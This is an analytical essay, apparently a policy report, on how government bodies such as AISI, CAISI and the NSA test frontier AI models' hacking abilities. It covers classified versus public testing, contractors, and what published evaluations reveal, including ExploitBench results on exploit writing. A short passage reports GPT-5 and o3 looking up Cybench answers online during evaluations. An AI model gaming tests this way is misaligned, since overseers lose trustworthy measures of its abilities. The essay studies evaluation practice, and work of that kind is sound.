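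AISI can use the knowledge of the NCSC's experts without employing them. Its cyber team lists the NCSC as a partner, and the help with Zero Energy's security design shows what such a partnership can involve. An expert can point out mistakes in a design without sharing the experience behind the advice.

The agencies get something in return. In April, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI. This gives GCHQ a reason to keep helping and AISI some bargaining power. But AISI can only share models that companies give it, and Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1.

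The partnership seems to produce results that the American center can't match, or at least can't publish. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Funding probably explains some of the difference. The companies also chose what to include, so CAISI may have found problems that the reports left out.

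### What CAISI can borrow

CAISI has a more formal way to get help through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which its predecessor set up in November 2024 and chaired. The founding members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce gives CAISI access to specialists and testing facilities that it could not afford itself. For instance, an NSA expert could review a cyber test, or an Energy Department laboratory could run part of one.

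The taskforce can't make another agency lend its best people, who already have full-time jobs. IFP says agencies can give more substantial help by lending staff to CAISI temporarily at no charge, or by paying CAISI to evaluate models for them. IFP calls these piecemeal solutions and thinks they wouldn't be enough even for a minimal version of the center, which it estimates would cost $26 million a year.

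The NSA announced its own AI Security Center in 2023. The center has mostly published advice on how to protect AI systems. It is an obvious partner for CAISI, but that doesn't mean CAISI's staff can consult the NSA's attackers. In June 2026, an executive order also gave the NSA the job of deciding which models count as covered frontier models.

The same order told the government to hire more cyber experts through the US Tech Force, a recruitment program that began in December 2025. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* reported that the program had brought in only ten people across all its specialties by the time of the order, so CAISI couldn't have counted on it for hackers. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, the center invited experts to get in touch in March. By the end of September,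 however, all six of its teams had stopped hiring.

### Private firms with customers on both sides

Contractors can be the quickest way to get offensive skill. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, was co-founded by David McGuire, previously a senior technical lead on the NSA's Red Team, which attacks government networks to test them. But SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* describes the ranges as a collection of "greatest hits" from its work for clients, built by people who carry out the same attacks in real companies. The firm doesn't present government experience as their source. AISI can legally buy knowledge gained from client work and publish results based on it, but might not be able to do the same with what a former government operator remembers.

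SpecterOps sells its ranges to AI developers as well as governments. It calls itself neutral, and it may be, but it has a financial reason not to upset either group. Irregular is in a similar position. It tested GPT-6 Astra, co-wrote with AISI a study of token budgets, and appears as an outside cyber evaluator in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

An automatic score limits how much a contractor can favor a developer. SpecterOps can't make a failed attempt to take over a network look successful, but it has more influence over how hard the network is to take over. A firm that wanted to please developers worried about regulation could make the range a bit too hard, and one that wanted to sell more ranges could make it too easy and then offer a harder one. There is no evidence that either firm has done this.

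Familiarity with a contractor's designs may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. If a developer buys a range from SpecterOps and trains its model on it, the model may do unusually well on a different range that the same people designed for AISI. AISI would then overestimate how well the model could attack an unfamiliar company. It could reduce this risk by commissioning designs that the contractor can't reuse and having its own staff change them afterward.

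Individuals can resolve conflicts of interest more easily than testing firms can. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, and the company's value has since risen greatly. A testing firm would have to give up its AI customers, which few firms would do for a government contract. Even if CAISI received the $84 million a year that IFP recommends, IFP's formula would leave only about $7 million of it for outside contracts and grants on all subjects.

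### Evaluators elsewhere in Europe

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has to rely on outsiders more than AISI does. The European Union has no intelligence service that hacks foreign networks, and its treaties leave national security to the member states. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with a separate contract for offensive cyber abilities.

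The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer. A contractor's conflict of interest therefore matters more for the AI Office than for AISI, because a company facing a fine would have good reason to ask who else had paid the tester. The office needs enough skilled staff to judge whether the contractor's tests are any good.

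France keeps its AI evaluators closer to its cyber experts than Britain does. In early 2025 it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, by linking existing bodies instead of building a large new one. One of them is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which reports to the same security office under the prime minister that helps run INESIA. ANSSI only does defensive work and is separate from the intelligence services and armed forces that carry out France's attacks. In Britain, AISI has to work with another department's defenders, at the NCSC, but they have a closer connection to attackers than ANSSI does because the NCSC is part of GCHQ.

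### Does the skill come without the secrets?

Former operators are much more useful to a public evaluator if their value comes mostly from skill rather than secrets. A criminal case suggests that much of it comes from skill. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence community and military admitted to US prosecutors that they had helped a company in the United Arab Emirates hack targets for the country's government. They had helped the company build advanced systems for breaking into phones, using some exploits it had bought from private firms. They were charged with export control violations and computer crimes, not with disclosing American secrets.

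Their skill evidently remained valuable without access to the NSA's stockpile. But people willing to break the law for a foreign government may also have used secrets they were supposed to keep, and outsiders couldn't easily tell. A former operator who follows the rules might be less useful to AISI.

The Turing Institute's advert for a leader of its offensive unit is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The institute asks for a practical background in cybersecurity and *eligibility* for Developed Vetting. It apparently thinks someone who has never held that clearance could already have the skill to lead research on new attacks, and could learn any necessary secrets later.

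Government experience also doesn't guarantee skill, since the Pentagon says its cyber operators need much more training. An experienced commercial tester who breaks into a different company every month may know more about ordinary corporate networks than a military operator who spent years on a few foreign targets. The military operator would probably be the better adviser on claims about foreign intelligence services.

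AISI could test how much the difference matters by showing a new range to former state hackers and to commercial testers, and asking each group separately which steps would stop an intruder in a real company. It could then compare their answers with the records of firms that investigate break-ins. If the former state hackers did no better, AISI could recruit from the much larger commercial pool without losing much.

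## What changes when the testing is classified?

If a government struggles to recruit experienced attackers to a public evaluator, it can give the testing to an intelligence agency that already employs them. The United States has moved in this direction since 2024. The agency's testers can use whatever secrets they have, but they can show classified results only to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work.

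### The 2024 plan

The first plan included both unclassified and classified testing. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release, including for cyber risks. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to build a capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of how much misuse of a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

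Agencies had to share the results of their safety tests with the institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on the tests' findings and whether the methods were adequate. An office outside the NSA, with its own tests for comparison, would have seen at least some of the NSA's results, though the public still wouldn't have.

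CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), these allow testing in classified environments, on models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which includes the NSA. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

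An evaluator who uses a model on a company's ordinary servers sends the company the text of every task, so to use classified tasks, the evaluator needs the model to run on computers approved for classified information.

Under these agreements, CAISI and the NSA could have tested the same models, one with public tasks and the other with secret ones, and checked whether the two sets ranked the models in the same order. A close match would have been a good reason to trust the public tests. The agencies may have done this privately, but the White House soon chose a different arrangement. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House worked on a new executive order (Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*).

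### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a new system for assessing models' hacking ability. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI.

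Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share these assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer might get a detailed report, a one-word answer or nothing.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. In the order, "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the decision about a particular model or even the decision to share an assessment. Mingyan Liu concludes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

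Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing meets the definition. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early to strengthen their defenses. In the order, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public might get the model considerably later. News reports often describe it instead as a period before public release.

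An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases (Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the voluntary approach to Senator Mark Warner the day after Trump signed the order, and disputed that the order was weaker than earlier drafts (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)).

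Thirty days is plenty of time to run a test that already exists. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range in four days, but it had spent five months building the range. The NSA would therefore need to have suitable tests ready before a model arrived.

Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit for new models, but developers still can't avoid being assessed. Christopher Koopman, head of the think tank Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but "can't decline the label".

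### From June to December 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the report as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

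The government stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations even though they were unclassified, so classification itself was not the reason for the pause. The pause is harder to justify than a secret benchmark, because CAISI had already published similar reports without exposing state secrets.

In a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure critical systems. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that American businesses learn about unsafe products from CAISI's reports on Chinese models. The NSA's work can't replace CAISI's for this purpose because businesses aren't allowed to read the NSA's findings.

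By July 23, CAISI had resumed publishing with a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, written with AISI. Publishing an assessment of a rival country's model suits the US government, so this is only weak evidence that CAISI would be free to publish an unwelcome finding about an unreleased American model.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, but the White House wouldn't reveal what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about the secrecy, an official told Axios that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework in Washington on August 4 with a group of companies that also included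 Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

On the same day, the White House told developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)), and Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI. The exclusion matters a lot for American models that are about to be released, because nobody can recall an open-weight model and a test could prevent the harm only in the weeks before release. It makes little difference once a model is public. The exclusion seems to apply only to the voluntary program, and Section 3(a) covers "AI models" in general, so the NSA could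 still download the model and run its secret benchmark on it without asking.

Pressure to publish the framework continued into the fall. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. The allegation was that the framework could be a cover for corruption. Outsiders can't confirm or refute this while the framework remains hidden, which also hurts the government if the allegation is false. A week later, the White House still hadn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.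 If it does, American secrecy could also reduce what AISI can test and publish.

As of early December 2026, the NSA's director can decide which models are covered, using tests and a threshold that the public can't see. The framework still appears to be unpublished, and the public doesn't know which models, if any, have been labeled as covered. The White House has since added an accord with AI companies that will give outside auditors a role (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

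CAISI has survived under its new name, CAISSI, and still does public work. In November, NIST announced that CAISSI was asking for comments on its draft guidance about measuring uplift. CAISSI also works openly with the NSA on some subjects. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices, and the last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The NSA has thus endorsed advice that AI companies should tell the public about their failures, while its own assessments of their models stay secret.

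### The case for secrecy

Publishing some tests would reveal the secrets they use. If a task depends on a flaw that only the NSA knows about, publishing the task would let the software's maker fix the flaw and might let other attackers exploit it first. Even publishing only a score could help a rival. Suppose the NSA announced that a new model had found 60 of the 100 flaws in its secret stock. A rival with access to the same model would learn that it could probably use the model to find more than half of those flaws too.

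This is a good argument for hiding the tasks and some of the scores, but a weaker one for hiding the threshold. The NSA could describe the threshold in general terms, for example as the ability to take over a monitored company network without human help, without revealing any flaw or method. OpenAI publishes a definition of its own "Critical" level. A developer that knew the exact cutoff score might train a model to score just below it, but would gain little, because the developer of a covered model is only asked to give access voluntarily.

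The argument for secrecy hardly applies to the framework. Publishing rules about confidentiality and the choice of trusted partners wouldn't expose an NSA exploit, and the White House official effectively conceded that the document was unclassified. The companies are handing over unreleased models, so their secrets do need protection, but the government can promise confidentiality in a published rulebook without revealing anything about a particular model.

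Secret tests also remain valid for later models, because the answers don't get into their training data, but an evaluator doesn't need classification for this. AISI keeps its own puzzles private and still publishes the results. Classification protects the tasks better, especially from the developer if the model runs on government computers, but ordinary confidentiality is probably enough for most tasks.

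The argument for classified testing that I find hardest to answer is that it can use real targets. AISI had to imitate a company network, and readers could reasonably ask whether it had left out something important. The NSA can test a model on an actual military network, with its real software, mistakes and usual defenders. It can also compare the model with its own operators on the same network. No public evaluator can do this, and the findings might be dangerous to publish while the weaknesses remain.

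Real targets make it harder to compare models, however. After a test, the defenders should fix what the model found, so the next model faces a harder network. If the second model does worse, the testers can't easily tell whether it is a weaker hacker. A simulated network that stays the same is better for comparing models, unless the NSA keeps an exact copy of the real one from before the repairs.

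Real military networks may also be a poor basis for a threshold that is supposed to protect everyone. A model that fails to break into Pentagon networks could still be a serious danger to a rural hospital. We can't tell whether the NSA has allowed for this, because we don't know what the threshold measures.

### The case against secrecy

Koopman complained that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark. A company in the voluntary program can at least ask whether its model is covered, and officials may choose to show it the assessment. But the company has no right to see the reasoning or to appeal. The order ends with a standard clause under which the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

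How much this matters depends on the consequences of the label. On paper there are almost none, because the developer can refuse to provide access. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, still called the system "de facto licensing" in Semafor. The order itself doesn't prove this, but he has a point. In June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market for about three weeks. A company that remembers this may not feel free to refuse a request from the same government, even if section 3 gives officials no power to punish it for refusing.

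Wrongly withholding the label is probably a harder mistake to correct than wrongly applying it, which is what critics mostly worry about. A developer whose model wrongly gets the label has a reason to complain and lawyers to help. If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the developer has no reason to object, and the hospitals and businesses at risk, which would gain most from a published result, may never learn that the NSA made a decision.

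Outsiders also can't correct errors in a test if they aren't allowed to see it. Liu argues that combining the roles of "standards-setter and verifier" without outside validation weakens the framework's credibility, since nobody with the right expertise can catch errors. That is slightly overstated, because the NSA has other experts and the director must consult CISA and others before deciding. But these people work for the same administration, and the order doesn't require any of them to repeat a test or record a disagreement.

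AISI published its router error on Zero Energy, so readers could see that the result was weak evidence of a model's ability to break in from outside. The NSA's testers presumably make mistakes too. If they had made this one, an official might have told the White House that a model could break into a hardened network from the internet, and no outsider could have pointed out the problem.

The 2024 memorandum would have provided some outside checking, since the institute would have received many of the NSA's results and judged the quality of the methods. Under Executive Order 14409, NIST is only one of the bodies that the agencies consult about setting up the system. Liu proposes to restore some outside checking through government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. She argues that they would have no stake in the result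 because they don't take money from AI developers. But they do take money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are much better protected against pressure from OpenAI than from the NSA.

Congress can also help correct mistakes. Members of the intelligence committees can see classified material, and Warner is vice-chair of the Senate committee. They can ask whether a test was any good, but they generally can't rerun it, and they have to be careful about what they tell the public.

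### An agency that uses the models it judges

The NSA also wants to use the models it assesses. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all of them. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the voluntary program was fully running.

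The NSA was using Mythos to test US military networks and was also testing how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. A separate directive in June had told defense and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay.

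This double role has an advantage, because people who use a model every day against difficult targets learn things about it that a short test would miss. If the NSA's operators find that a model saves them weeks of work, that is better evidence that it helps a state hack than anything AISI could produce.

It also gives the agency conflicting interests of its own. A low threshold would cover more models, so the NSA could ask for early access to more of them. But if the NSA found that a model was very dangerous, another part of the government might restrict it, and the NSA could lose a tool it wants. Parts of the agency did lose access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute. I can't tell which interest is stronger, so I wouldn't assume that the NSA exaggerates models' abilities or that it plays them down, but we would have no way to notice if it did either.

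The software flaws that a model finds during testing create a conflict over whether to disclose them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days in about a month. The government can have a covered model for up to that long before the model's release to trusted partners. An agency that defends American networks would want the software makers to fix those flaws quickly, but one that attacks foreign networks might prefer to keep some of them secret, as the NSA did for about five years with the flaw that EternalBlue exploits.

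The order does favor fixing vulnerabilities in one respect. Section 2 has the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, form a clearinghouse to find them and coordinate patches. Developers' access agreements are also supposed to limit how the government uses their models. But the details of those limits belong in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may use an unreleased model for its own operations, or whether it has to report what the model finds.

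Splitting the roles between two agencies would help, but so would letting a competent body that doesn't want to use the models see the NSA's results. The NSA's double role would then worry me much less. AISI also designs its own tests, runs them and announces the results, but this causes less concern because AISI doesn't hack foreign networks and readers can see enough of its methods to object.

### One sentence about a secret test

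The public learned the best-known result of the NSA's work with AI models from a single sentence. On June 11, 2026, Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours, rather than the weeks one might have expected. He attributed this to General Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command. The hearing was an open session on AI policy. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, none of whom worked for the NSA; they came from a trade association, two think tanks and a research institute.

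Warner was arguing for mandatory testing. In the longer quotation on the blog Virtual Uncle, he thanks God that the company was Anthropic and warns against relying on voluntary tests when the next chief executive might be less ethical. He had a reason to choose a striking example, though this doesn't mean he invented or distorted it.

Twelve days later, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported a more cautious account from an anonymous US official. The official said that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the tests and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time. The two accounts therefore conflict on the main point. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

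AISI's first published test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones shows how much is missing:

| | AISI's test | Warner's account of the NSA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 3 of 10 attempts | "almost all" of an unknown number of systems |
| What counted as success | taking over the whole network | breaking in, or perhaps only finding flaws |
| Starting point | a foothold inside the network | unknown |
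| Active defenders | none | unknown |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt | unknown |
| Human help during the attack | none | unknown |
| Results for other models | yes | none |

The number of systems matters a great deal. If the testers had tried ten and Mythos had got into nine, "almost all" would be fair, but the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on similar systems would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it had got into 90 of 100, the interval would be about 82% to 95%. Both calculations assume that the testers chose the systems at random, but they may have started with the ones they thought were weakest.

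"Hours" is just as hard to interpret, because the testers could have run many copies of the model at once. A hundred copies working for five hours do 500 hours of work, which would take one person more than 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. That would still be impressive, and an attacker could do the same, but the model's advantage would come partly from the number of copies and not only from speed or skill.

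The most important missing detail is probably what access the model had at the start. Governments usually keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers almost certainly gave the model some access that a foreign hacker would have to gain first. They might also have given it documents, passwords or other tools. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in the Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read the sentence literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports his correction and describes how social media users turned an authorized test into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

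An outsider can still infer that the NSA or its partners almost certainly tested Mythos on sensitive government systems, because the accounts from Warner, the anonymous official and the later New York Times report fit together. The model very likely found real weaknesses quickly, since both accounts of the test include this. Rudd is less likely to have made up the result to impress a senator, because it embarrasses the agency that helps protect those systems. He might have exaggerated it to get more money for defense, but that would have been risky because the senator could ask to see the evidence.

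It doesn't follow from Warner's sentence that Mythos could break into classified networks from outside, do so without being caught, or do it better than other models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, who wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, wrote that June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. Warner's sentence can't settle whether they were right, because he gave no result for any other model. He also didn't say which version of Mythos the NSA had tested.

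Warner's sentence should have done little to change the views of someone who had already read AISI's results. AISI couldn't show whether the model would do as well against a real, carefully protected network. The NSA was in a position to find out, and may well have done so, but the public can't tell from his sentence without knowing where the model started and who, if anyone, was trying to stop it.

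## What do the published reports reveal and leave out?

Senator Warner's sentence about the NSA's test of Mythos left out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the test. Public evaluators usually publish more, but the amount varies widely, and newer reports aren't always more detailed than older ones.

The two most detailed reports are the oldest. CAISI and AISI, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and another on OpenAI's o1 a month later (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek followed in September 2025. It compared three of the Chinese company's models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That December, CAISI published a much shorter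 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods.

The table compares these reports with three from 2026: AISI's on Mythos Preview, CAISI's on GLM-5.2, and their joint report on Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. It covers only what the reports contain about hacking.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | o1 (2024) | Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Mythos Preview (2026) | GLM-5.2 (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
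|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | both | both | CAISI | AISI | CAISI | both |
| Model version | exact | early version, faults described | name and release date | name only | exact | name and release date |
| Safeguards | not stated | some not yet added | see DeepSeek report | not stated | described in detail | US models' outer filters off, Kimi's own on |
| Scaffold | described | described | see DeepSeek report | not stated | described | not stated |
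| Budget per attempt | 100 messages (US tests) | 100 messages (US tests) | see DeepSeek report | 2.5, 50 or 100 million tokens | 1 million weighted tokens or 300 messages | 100 million tokens (range only) |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 10 | see DeepSeek report | 5 or 10 | not stated | 10 (range only) |
| Task content | public set, some private tasks described | public set, some private tasks described | public sets | outline | public sets | public set, outline of range |
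| Human baseline | competition results | competition results | none | estimate of 20 hours | none | estimate of 20 hours |
| Comparison models named | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | only GLM-5.2 |
| Limits stated | at length | at length | none for hacking | yes | some | yes |
| Developer's say | saw early findings | saw early findings | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Intelligence input | none mentioned | NSA experts read transcripts | none mentioned | none mentioned | none mentioned | none mentioned |

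AISI's report on GPT-5.5 also named its comparison models. It disclosed that a configuration problem had kept AISI from checking the final version of OpenAI's safeguards, a failure readers could not have discovered themselves.

A model's name doesn't always show which version was tested. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported on the newer version of Mythos Preview, which had the same name as the weaker version AISI tested first. When CAISI published a score for "Mythos Preview" that July, readers couldn't tell which version the score was for.

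The 2024 reports disclose that the institutes shared their first findings with each company before it released its model, but not whether the company could ask for changes. A company that can only correct factual errors has much less influence than one that can remove a result. This concern hardly applies to GLM-5.2 itself, since CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. But CAISI compared it with American models whose outer safeguards were off, and the terms on which it got those models aren't public.

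### What the 2024 reports had

For o1, the American institute published the success rate on each of the 40 puzzles in Cybench, along with the time the first human team took to solve it in competition. o1 solved 45% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts, while the best other model solved 35%. The list of puzzles makes this lead look narrower, because o1 solved only three that no other model did, all of them in cryptography. The standard error on o1's overall score was also 8 percentage points. This suggests that o1 was better at cryptography puzzles and perhaps a little better at hacking in general. None of the 2026 reports in the table gives results task by task, so readers can't check their headline scores in this way.

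The summary of the o1 report gives the model's success rate on the British institute's apprentice-level tasks as 46%, the same as the best other model's, but the results section gives it as 36%. There were 13 of these tasks, and no whole number of successes gives 36%, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%. Someone probably copied the figure from o1's score on apprentice-level tasks in *finding* vulnerabilities, which appears a little later and is also 36%. The error is small, but a reader could find it only because the institute published the number of tasks and the separate scores.

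The British institute, AISI, previously rated its tasks from 0 to 6. Level 4 represented the skill of an expert, and levels 5 and 6 the skills of moderately and well-resourced states. AISI had no tasks at the top two levels, and it explained in the o1 report that such tasks are "inherently difficult" to build because these attackers are so sophisticated and use so many resources. The four tiers that AISI now describes stop at expert, so someone who has seen only those tiers could easily mistake "expert" for the limit of human ability.

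The o1 report is the only one in the table with a stated contribution from an intelligence agency. Experts from the NSA, CISA and the American institute read the records of what the models did on Cybench and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the puzzles were and what the results implied for real hacking. The institute did not publish those opinions, so readers can't tell whether the NSA's experts thought the test was any good. The agency's involvement therefore gives the report more authority but adds no evidence. The experts' advice may have influenced the institute's list of abilities it still needed to test, which includes moving through a network, keeping access to it and evading its defenses.

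In both 2024 reports, the institutes warned that their results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" across models. For the Claude report, they tuned their scaffold mainly to Claude to avoid underrating the new model, knowing this could be unfair to the others. In its later reports, CAISI presents the ranking of models as a main finding. It has better grounds for this than its predecessor did, because it uses more tasks and a common scale, but the choice of comparison models now matters much more.

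### Scores that readers can argue with

The Kimi K2 Thinking report is short, but it gives scores for seven named models. These are the results for hacking, in percent:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

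CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. Many people wouldn't call that gap modest. Kimi also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on one test and lost to it on the other. Readers can disagree with CAISI's summary because CAISI published the names and numbers behind it.

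CAISI has also published evidence that cheating may have inflated some of the scores it reported. NIST reports that when CAISI staff studied transcripts of the Cybench tests, they found three instances in which GPT-5 had looked up an answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so, but none for the DeepSeek models they checked. Such cheating would exaggerate the American lead, but not by much. Even if GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 puzzles entirely by cheating, removing those solutions would lower its score by 7.5 points, and it led DeepSeek V3.1 by 33.5.

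### How ExploitBench works

The 2026 reports on Chinese models rely heavily on ExploitBench, a newer test that divides exploit writing into 16 achievements, or flags, and records how far a model gets. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that most tests of exploit writing are too crude because they record only success or failure, and often count a crash as success. Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it.

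The benchmark measures exploit writing, not the ability to find zero-days, because the model receives the patch for each of the 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets three runs of up to 300 turns, where a turn is a round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley credit the model with everything it achieves in any run. A grading program creates new random secrets for each check and awards a flag only if the exploit can do something that requires real control, such as reading a hidden value from memory. A model therefore can't pass by claiming success or repeating an old answer.

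These are the numbers of flaws, out of 41, on which three models earned at least one flag at each stage without coaching:

| Stage | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
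| Run the attacker's own code | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw in V8. Most models got no further than the sandbox, but Mythos Preview got past it on about half the flaws and then usually ran its own code.

CAISI reports the percentage of all available flags that a model earns, which is easy to misread as how often the model takes over the target. If all 16 flags are available, a model that triggers every flaw but never gains control would earn 5 of them each time, or 31%. A model that scores 32% might therefore never take over the target.

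The test setup also affects the results. Lee and Brumley ran the test again with coaching, in which the scaffold reminds a model to submit its work or keep going. With coaching, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. CAISI disclosed that it had used such reminders for GLM-5.2 but didn't say whether it had used them for Kimi K3.

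### Kimi K3

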